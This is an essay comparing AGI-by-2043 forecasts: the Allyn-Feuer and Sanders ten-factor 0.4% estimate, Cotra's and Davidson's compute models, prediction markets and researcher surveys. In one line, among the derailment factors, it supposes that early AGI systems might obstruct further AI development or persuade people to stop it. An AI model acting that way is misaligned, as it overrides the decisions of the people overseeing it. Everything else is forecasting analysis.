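# Ted Sanders's under 1% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043, compared with other forecasts

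## The 2023 estimate: ten probabilities multiplied to 0.4%

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters interpret the evidence differently and partly because they are forecasting different events. In June 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that there was a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all human work at human cost or less. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who each modelled the computation that advanced AI would need, gave far higher odds for related events, as did users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus and surveyed AI researchers.

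Allyn-Feuer had a doctorate in bioinformatics and directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders had a doctorate in applied physics, had advised semiconductor companies, and was an engineer at OpenAI, though the paper did not represent the company's views. He also had a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both men thought AGI was likely in the long run and potentially dangerous, and they wrote that their result had surprised them.

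### The contest and its definition

The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, by Jason Schukraft and Peter Favaloro, invited essays in March 2023 on two questions: the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, supposing it came by 2070. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for six winning essays. The judges were anonymous, but Open Philanthropy published their starting probabilities for AGI by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

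The organisers used "AGI" to mean roughly AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require systems already in large-scale use by the deadline, and they called such AI "transformative AGI". They based this reading on the organisers' stated concern about existential risk. A superintelligent system that wipes out humanity with an engineered virus needs to do so only once, so its hourly cost and its skill at ordinary jobs hardly matter. Because the organisers' definition emphasised both, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that it must concern the other kind of danger, in which AI takes over human work on a large scale.

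This definition is very demanding. Self-driving vehicles that eliminate every driving job would not meet it. Conversational AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, would not meet it either if it took outsized computing resources to run. Robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-wage workers would also fall short, as would a clear trend pointing to success in 2050. For "roughly human cost" the authors used $25 an hour, covering computation, a robot body if the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They chose this figure to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

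The definition may not require all of this. The organisers asked what AI *could* do at human cost, which is a question about capability, and they also welcomed essays about looser concepts. One reader of the paper argued that a superhuman AI capable of threatening humanity should count even if it is expensive. On that reading, cheap operation and robots are no longer required, and multiplying the paper's remaining probabilities gives about 4%. Also removing the requirement for mass production of chips and power raises the figure to about 9%, close to the bottom of the judges' range. So much of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' estimates depends on how the question is interpreted.

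### The ten factors

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named ten events that they considered necessary for transformative AGI by 2043. They combined the probabilities with a standard rule: the chance that several events all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. Every term after the first is called a conditional probability. The last column below shows the running product.

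| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
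| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The 60% for algorithms is based partly on the difficulty of tasks that had looked much easier than AGI but remained unsolved. Ants walk with about 250,000 neurons, while engineers had spent decades on robots that walk. Biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm, yet nobody could make a simulated worm crawl or eat. Around $100 billion of investment in self-driving cars had not affected the job market for taxi drivers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but six years later there was a global shortage of them. The reasons for optimism were the pace of recent progress and the twenty years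 left to work in.

A less familiar requirement is that AI learn faster than humans do. People learn skilled work by trying, seeing what happens and trying again, over twenty or thirty years. An AI chef that refines its technique after each soufflé has to wait for each one to bake, however fast its chips are. If AI with humanlike learning abilities appeared in the late 2030s and then had to learn at a human pace, it would miss the 2043 deadline by decades. The authors thought AI might learn faster from realistic simulations, from huge collections of recordings of people at work, or by having many machines practise at once and pool what they learn. They gave these methods a 40% chance of working well enough across the whole economy, and suspected that was too high.

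The lowest probability, 16%, is for cost. They estimated that matching the computation of a human brain on 2023 hardware would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the price had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

The estimate includes robots because most human work involves moving things, and few purely electronic jobs pay more than $25 an hour. If a robot lasts 20,000 working hours and $10 of the hourly budget goes on its body, it can cost up to $200,000, which seemed achievable. Building enough robots would be harder, since AI might need 40 million new ones a year to do a tenth of the world's work. Chips and electricity raise the same problem of scale. Sanders and his coauthor spread their uncertainty evenly over seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to more than a billion, with matching numbers of power plants.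 They thought the lowest level almost certainly achievable and the highest almost impossible, and their average probability across the seven levels was 46%.

The remaining five factors are the chances that various interruptions would not delay transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 70% chance that regulation would not, because societies have held back technologies they already had, such as nuclear power and human cloning, and they expected mass anxiety over jobs to push governments to act. They put the chance of avoiding an AI-caused delay at 90%, since early AGI systems might obstruct further development or persuade people to stop. For war, they estimated a 40% chance of a severe conflict and a 75% chance that such a conflict would delay transformative AGI past 2043, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding that delay. They worried most about a Chinese invasion of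 Taiwan, which had 92% of the most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of causing too long a delay. They also estimated a 10% chance of a depression, and a 50% chance that a depression would delay transformative AGI past 2043.

The five interruptions together lower the estimate less than the cost factor alone. The chances of avoiding each interruption multiply to about 38%, so removing all five raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 1.1%, while setting the cost factor to 100% raises it to 2.5%. Sanders and his co-author invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get past 10%. The arithmetic partly supports that prediction. Doubling all five technical factors (capping them at 100%) and removing any deliberate slowdown by people or AI gives only 14%. If all ten factors were equal, each would have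 to be about 79% to give 10%, and about 92% to give 45%, the most bullish judge's estimate.

### Christiano's objection

That difficulty can be as much a reason to doubt the method as to trust it. In the online discussion of the paper, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), objected mainly to the multiplication itself. Suppose five independent quantities each follow a bell curve. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Christiano thought progress towards AGI was much more like the sum.

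Strength in one area could offset weakness in another in many ways. Better algorithms need less computation, and therefore fewer chips and power plants. A more capable AI could manage with cruder robots. Many copies learning in parallel can compensate for slow learning by each, and Christiano guessed that running 10,000 copies would cut the elapsed time at least tenfold. Christiano did withdraw part of his criticism. The cost step does let efficient algorithms make up for slow hardware progress, since it combines a range of possible computing needs with a range of possible chip prices. But that trade-off happens within one step, and the other steps remain separate requirements.

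Christiano also argued that a war over Taiwan, a shortage of chips or a slow training process would delay AGI rather than make it impossible. On this view, several things can go wrong and AGI can still arrive by 2043, so a forecaster should add up the likely delays and ask whether they push AGI past that date.

Sanders replied that the paper already treats wars, pandemics and depressions as delays. The 70% for war is the chance that war does not delay transformative AGI past 2043, so it allows for wars that delay it by only a year or two. Sanders explained that the first five factors assume no derailments, and the last five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that would otherwise succeed. He answered the complaint about bell curves by saying that the probabilities were conditional. For instance, the 46% for chips and power was much higher than the authors would have given without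 assuming success in the earlier steps.

Christiano objected that if 70% is only the ratio between the chance of AGI after thinking about war and the chance before, then war is one reason to expect AGI later, and a fair list would also include reasons to expect it sooner. Another commenter calculated the effect of adding three such reasons: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. Sanders conceded that the paper had given no explicit probability to such scenarios, and that including them was "very reasonable" and leads to much higher numbers.

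### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the general danger of multiplying probabilities, and their cautionary example was the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had divided the campaign into "six stages of doom" and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. Trump won the nomination, and in hindsight Silver's mistake was to treat the stages as independent, because a candidate who has survived five is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.

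The authors thought they had avoided this error because they reconsidered each factor assuming the earlier ones had gone well. They also thought they had not overlooked alternative routes, since their steps are generic and assume little beyond AI that runs on ordinary silicon chips. As a check, they applied the same method to 2100. They dropped the fast-learning requirement, because there would be time to train AI at a human pace, and raised the other nine factors to between 75% and 99%, which gives a product of 41%.

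The 2100 figure refutes the cruder complaint that a long chain of factors can only produce a tiny number. It can't show that the inputs for 2043 are right or that all ten events are necessary, and neither can conditioning. Conditioning corrects for events that tend to occur together, which was Silver's problem. Christiano's five bell curves were independent, so their conditional probabilities are one half each. The chance that all five exceed their averages is therefore 1 in 32, but the outcome didn't require all five to do so.

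The conditioning is not always thorough. One commenter noted that if chip production had vastly expanded, much less would presumably depend on Taiwan, so the war factor ought to be higher than 70%. Sanders called this a great criticism and allowed that the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories stood in 2023. The interruption factors are also based on the assumption that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will come in the last five years or so, when even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. The paper acknowledges this. A reader who becomes more optimistic about the technology should therefore raise the interruption factors too, because changing one number without adjusting the others will keep the answer too low.

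Sanders's reply seems right about the interruptions, since the chance of being on course can legitimately be multiplied by the chance of staying there. But those factors account only for the fall from 1.1% to 0.4%. The reply is a weaker defense of multiplying the first five factors, where strengths can offset weaknesses, and it leaves out most of what might speed things up. It is hard to say how much that omission matters. The paper's figure for chips and power already allows for extraordinarily fast growth, so adding the commenter's rescues counts some of the same luck twice, and rescuing a world that is decades behind schedule is harder than derailing one that is on schedule. Still, giving each of the three rescues even a 1% chance would push the estimate above 1%. Sanders also offered, as a guess without much thought, a 3% chance of transformative AGI by 2053. If ten extra years raise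 the probability about sevenfold, anything that saves ten years of work should do about the same.

AI itself is the most likely thing to save that much time, and Sanders and Christiano agreed that their biggest difference was over how much it would help. Christiano expected automated research to shorten the wait radically, well before machines could do every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much less from AI that was still expensive or only about as clever as people. They pointed out that millions of clever people don't do AI research because nobody pays them to, and that steam engines, electricity and computer-aided chip design all helped to improve themselves without setting off explosive growth.

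## The compute-based models of Cotra and Davidson, 2020 to 2026

Cotra and Davidson forecast the arrival of advanced AI by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, which later ran the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Cotra's 2020 draft report was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Such AI need not do every job or work for less than $25 an hour.

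### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's method starts with the human brain, the only existing system that can do everything people do. The brain has about 1e15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) synapses, or connections between neurons, and each passes a signal about once a second on average. Counting each signal as one arithmetic operation, or FLOP, gives about 1e15 operations per second (FLOPS). Cotra added a tenfold margin and used 1e16 in several calculations.

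Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train a model of about this size, using several reference points she called biological anchors. The lowest is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is the computation all animals' brains performed over the history of evolution. For the anchors in between, she extrapolated from how much more training neural networks need as they get larger. These estimates depend on how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Training takes fairly little computation if that is a few seconds, but each example takes vastly more if it is months.

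The anchors run from about 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, while GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 1e23 to train. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the extremes roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model that trains on tasks lasting hours to days leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

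The last step compares the compute needed with what a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that chips would get cheaper, and that companies would spend more on their largest training runs. Her probability for each year is the share of the distribution that developers could afford by then. For example, if they could afford 1e30 FLOP in some year, and 40% of the distribution lay below 1e30 after allowing for better algorithms, the probability for that year would be 40%.

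In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took the results to mean more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own view in 2020 was similar, with about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Drawing straight lines between her figures gives roughly a third by 2043 on her 2020 view and a little over half on her 2022 view.

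Cotra changed her forecast mainly because she lowered the level of ability she thought AI would need. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it could help develop the remaining abilities. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated AI developers made the field ten times faster, building one would take one year.

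Cotra had also assumed that transformative AI would have to master unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, which might take very costly training. After lowering the bar, she thought the first automated AI researchers could manage without this ability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, required fast learning across the whole economy. Cotra has since revised her forecast again, giving about a one-in-four chance by 2028 and even odds by 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone, AI that makes AI research about ten times faster.

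Cotra's 2020 dates were probably too late, and Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, later found that their efficiency had roughly tripled each year. She started from a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative system that nobody has built. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

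### How much the brain computes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Cotra's general approach was sound but her brain figure was about 100,000 times too low. They raised it about 1,000-fold because Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial units, with hundreds of thousands of parameters, to reproduce the signals of a single pyramidal neuron. They raised it another 100-fold because a neuron also processes its inputs when it stays silent. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, so they counted 100 rounds of computation each second instead of only the one that ends in a signal.

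The result was 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS, near the top of the range of about 1e15 to 1e21 that Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had found by several methods.

Christiano thought that experience with AI already counted against numbers this high. If they were a good guide, matching the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI had matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons seemed about as competent as insects, though these numbers implied they should be worse than a nematode. He also doubted the biological argument. Synapses contain many proteins, but they do many things besides compute, and he could think of no use for so much calculation inside each neuron when so little information passes between neurons.

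Sanders replied that he and his coauthor did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than people at some tasks. Their cost estimate does allow for AI that needs much less computation than a brain, but the brain figure still sets the middle of their range. Christiano's examples suggest that the middle is too high, though they don't prove it, because recognising images may be unusually easy for computers, and transformative AGI has to do the hardest jobs as well.

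The two sides were closer on training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Cotra's lowest anchor was probably right, since people learn their jobs within one lifetime. Even with their higher estimate for the brain, they put training at 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, which is in the lower half of Cotra's range. Their pessimism comes much more from the cost of running trained AI.

### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered ten possible levels for the computation needed to run one AGI, from 1e16 FLOPS or less up to 1e25 or more, and gave each a 10% chance. In 2023, one dollar an hour bought about 4e14 FLOPS. They gave a 98% chance that this amount would grow at least tenfold by 2043, 48% for at least 100-fold, 8% for at least 1,000-fold and 2% for 10,000-fold or more. They then multiplied the chance of each level by the chance that chips would improve enough to bring its cost below $25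 an hour.

| FLOPS to run one AGI | Chance of this level | Improvement in chips required | Chance of that improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 1e17 | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 1e18 | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1e19 | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1e20 or more | 60% | Beyond the range considered | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, which the authors round to 16%. Nearly two thirds of that total comes from the top row, where they give only a 10% chance that AGI needs 1e16 FLOPS or less. Cotra used 1e16 as her working figure for the entire brain. Anyone who expected AGI to need about that much would raise the cost factor from 16% to 98% without being more optimistic about chips.

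The calculation is also sensitive to rounding. Several combinations, such as 1e17 FLOPS on chips ten times better, come to exactly $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat them as failures. This is defensible because the $25 also has to cover training and a robot. Counting them as successes would raise the factor to about 25%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described their distribution as "extremely optimistic" compared with Cotra's view, because it gives a substantial chance to AGI that needs a thousandth of a brain's computation or less. That is optimistic relative to their own estimate of the brain's computation, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS. A thousandth of that is 1e17 to 1e18 FLOPS, which is still 10 to 100 times Cotra's 1e16. They made the same comparison for training, where a thousandth of their 1e30 FLOP is 1e27, about a thousand times Cotra's lowest anchor.

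They also treat the computation that AGI needs as a single unknown number, while in Cotra's model the training requirement falls every year. If it halved every two and a half years, it would fall about 250-fold between 2023 and 2043. At the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI found, it would fall about that much in five years. These rates apply to training models, not running them, and they may not last. But anyone who expects the computation needed to run models to fall similarly should put much more weight on the upper rows of the table.

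### From 0.4% to 59%

A reader who thinks AGI will need little computation would change several of the paper's ten factors. Setting the cost factor to 100% raises the estimate from 0.4% to 2.5%. Such AI would also need few chips and power plants, and raising that factor from 46% to 98% brings the estimate to 5.3%. If AI that does all intellectual work would be transformative enough, robots are unnecessary and the estimate becomes 8.9%. If AI can also learn most jobs from recorded data and from many copies practising at once, the fast-learning factor goes to 100%, which raises the estimate to 22%. Finally, if AGI could arrive well before 2043, its development would have time to recover from a war or a depression. Removing all five interruptions raises the estimate to 59%.

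This arithmetic is illustrative, not anyone's forecast. Setting so many factors to 100% is too generous, and leaving out robots changes the question. But several of the five changes follow from the same belief about computation, so they are not independent. After all five, the only substantial uncertainty left is the paper's 60% for algorithms. The result is close to the probability of a little over 50% that Cotra's 2022 dates imply under her looser definition.

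### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra's but adds the effects of AI that can do only some jobs. Davidson defined AGI as AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put it to work within a year. The definition covers the thinking involved in a plumber's job but not the physical work.

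Davidson's model tracks "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His median guess was that training AGI would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is more than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated. He also guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, though he thought a range from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

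Davidson called the time it takes to cross this gap "takeoff". Assuming people did all the research, he estimated about eight years with a simple calculation and about twelve with one that allowed for more bottlenecks. Letting AI take over research tasks as it improved cut the estimate to five. After he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, including the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work, the median was about three years.

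Partial automation speeds up AI research before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. Faster progress then produces AI that can automate more tasks.

Davidson's model had a median AGI date of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not discuss Davidson's model, but their probability of AGI by 2043 was 0.4%, compared with about 50% in his.

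Much of that difference comes from what they were forecasting. Davidson's date is when AI *could* do all cognitive work, and his model ignores delays in putting it to use. He separately guessed that, if AI is safe to deploy, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Requiring robots and large-scale use would therefore push his median well past 2043. The probability by 2043 would probably still be far above 0.4%, because the model's wide range of dates includes much earlier ones.

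### Whether AI will speed up its own arrival

The two forecasts also differ on how much AI will speed up its own development, which Sanders and Christiano had agreed was their main disagreement. Sanders suggested that if AI improves itself quickly, the paper's probabilities will look too low and too independent of one another. Davidson's model shows how this could happen. In it, automated research improves algorithms and chips together, and the prospect of profit attracts more money for both, so success in one area makes success in the others more likely.

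Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their doubts largely on hardware. They estimated that running 1e21 FLOPS on the best chips of 2023 would use about $100,000 worth of electricity an hour. They argued that even superhuman chip designers might not quickly get around the physical limits on the energy efficiency of transistors. In the comments on an online forum's page for their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the two made a similar point about construction, arguing that the world already has narrow AI and expensive human-level intelligence (presumably meaning people), and that neither suggests an explosion in how fast chip factories and power plants can be built.

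These are good reasons to expect slow progress in hardware, but they have little bearing on algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99% sure that if AGI reaches human cost by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than a brain. The physics of transistors doesn't limit how quickly researchers can find algorithms that efficient.

A better argument against rapid acceleration is that AI research needs computers. In the discussion of Cotra's 2022 update, one reader pointed out that recent advances on difficult benchmarks had combined fairly simple techniques with massive computation. If experiments are the bottleneck, replacing researchers with AI won't make the computers faster. Davidson's model includes diminishing returns to research and bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do, but the size of these effects was largely a guess in 2023.

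### Newer models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. According to Astral Codex Ten, both were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI. This suggests the model's original dates were too late, but the 2030 date still depends on an untested guess about how much training AGI needs.

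Later forecasters have relied less on comparisons with the brain and more on measurements of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's original model estimated the effective compute required using tests by METR, which measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Eli Lifland's median is the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

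Such dates can move by years in a few months. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2033 in July after corrections to the group's model. During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, moved his median for full automation of AI research from about the start of 2032 to the start of 2034. He became more optimistic about the pace of progress in 2026, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected AI to advance faster that year than in 2025, partly because more useful AI speeds up research.

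All these medians fall well before 2043, but automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than doing nearly all human work cheaply and at scale. If AI automates AI research in the early 2030s, about a decade will remain before 2043. That is easily enough time for Davidson's three-year takeoff, but it might not be enough for building tens of millions of robots a year, with the chip factories and power plants to run them.

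## Community forecasts and surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts depend on a few very uncertain numbers about computation. Forecasting sites and survey organisers instead ask many people when they expect AGI and combine the answers. The sites take forecasts continuously from anyone, and the organisers survey AI researchers every few years. Most of the results imply a chance of AGI by 2043 far above 0.4%, though none concerns exactly the event that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined.

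### Metaculus

Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into a community forecast. Users compete for reputation, not money. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, the site scores each user's accuracy and gives some users' predictions more weight than others'.

Metaculus' main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single AI system to pass four tests. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to identify the AI. It must score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and 90% on average. It must solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt. Finally, it must direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary written instructions.

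In February 2025 the community's median date was April 2030, and about 1,500 people had taken part. The community gave a 75% chance by April 2038, so its probability for 2043 was above 75%. By March 2026 the median had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. If the rest of the distribution moved by the same amount, the community's probability for 2043 was still above 75%.

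An easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a less demanding conversation test, do school-level mathematics, use common-sense reasoning about sentences and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In July 2023, a month after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their paper, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. By December 2024 the median was October 2026.

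The paper's factors give a rough idea of how much the definition matters. The four tests of the main question don't require cheap operation or mass production, and removing those requirements raises the paper's estimate from 0.4% to about 9%. None of the tests involves learning a job, so removing the fast-learning factor as well raises it to about 23%. In relative terms, the definition therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.4% and 75%, but the Metaculus users' 75% is still more than three times the adjusted estimate of 23%.

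### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and a share's price serves as a probability. Users trade in a virtual currency, which they can buy with real money and donate to charity but can't cash out.

The site takes the date on its AI page from Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market in which about 1,100 people have traded. They bet on the year when an AI will first be able to pass a high-quality Turing test, in which judges question it for hours and do their best to expose it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their trials, but those conversations lasted five minutes.

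The market's expected year for AGI was 2032 in December 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. These figures are easy to misread because they are averages, not medians, and traders treat "2049" as "2049 or later". If traders gave 2030 a 60% chance and 2049 or later a 40% chance, the site would display 2038, even though traders thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. One user noticed that the site displayed 2031 when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 alone added up to 62%.

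Since no date counts as later than 2049, an average of 2046 means traders gave at most about a 60% chance to 2043 or earlier, and probably much less. But a jump of ten years in two months may be due more to the market than to AI. Traders have pointed out that nobody seems to be planning a suitable test, and that companies have little reason to train AI to deceive the judges. A capable system might therefore never prove that it qualifies.

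Other Manifold markets define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, traders' estimate fell from 57% in early 2025 to 29% in April 2026. Their estimate for AGI before 2028 fell from 47% in early 2025 to 15% in May 2026. A rule change may explain part of both declines. In November 2025, a moderator tied these markets to *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. That market's creator wants to capture truly human-level intelligence, "mentally, not physically", and calls the definition a work in progress.

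Long horizons make such prices less reliable. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2043 costs 40 cents in 2026, and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. The trader can buy the opposite share for 60 cents and expect to get back 80 cents on average. That gain of a third comes to only 1.7% a year over 17 years, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. For people who expect AGI soon, the winnings also might not be worth much after it arrives.

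Real-money prediction markets have mostly offered shorter-term bets. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the next year. Whether OpenAI makes such an announcement would depend partly on what it chooses to call AGI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The table shows the years by which the combined answers gave each milestone a 50% chance.

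| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the two question wordings at random, so the two groups of respondents probably had similar views about AI.

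The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered particular ones, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last. This probably brought difficult cases to mind. The word "task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, while a job includes deciding what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

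For tasks, the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2043. For occupations, they gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which gives about 13% by 2043 by the same method.

Both wordings cover physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, so they are closer to the paper's definition than Metaculus's tests are. They are stricter than the paper in including every task rather than nearly all, but looser in not requiring anyone to build the robots, chip factories and power plants. Removing those requirements from the paper's calculation raises its estimate only to about 1.4%. That is a thirtieth of the figure for tasks and about a ninth of the figure for occupations, so neither figure gives the paper much support.

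### The forecasting tournament and the expert panel

Sanders took part in a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. The institute also recruited "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Their median date for AGI was 2081, far later than that of Metaculus users, although the tests for AGI were much like those in Metaculus's main question.

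Like Sanders, other good forecasters expected a long wait. But a median of 2081 is compatible with a probability for 2043 many times higher than 0.4%, and forecasters who do well on questions about the next year or two may not do well on this one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

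The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters called LEAP. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050 in a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

This target is easier than the paper's in most respects, since it needs no robots and allows a much higher price. A budget five times as large would raise the paper's cost factor from 16% to about 25%. With that change, and without the factors for robots, chips and power, the paper's estimate would be a little over 2%. The panel's median of 2050 implies a probability below 50% for 2043, which is lower than that of Metaculus users but probably far above 2%.

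### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used these sources

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited Metaculus on the chance of war but gave it little weight because its forecasters have no money at stake. They did not use the site's forecast dates for AGI in any of their ten factors.

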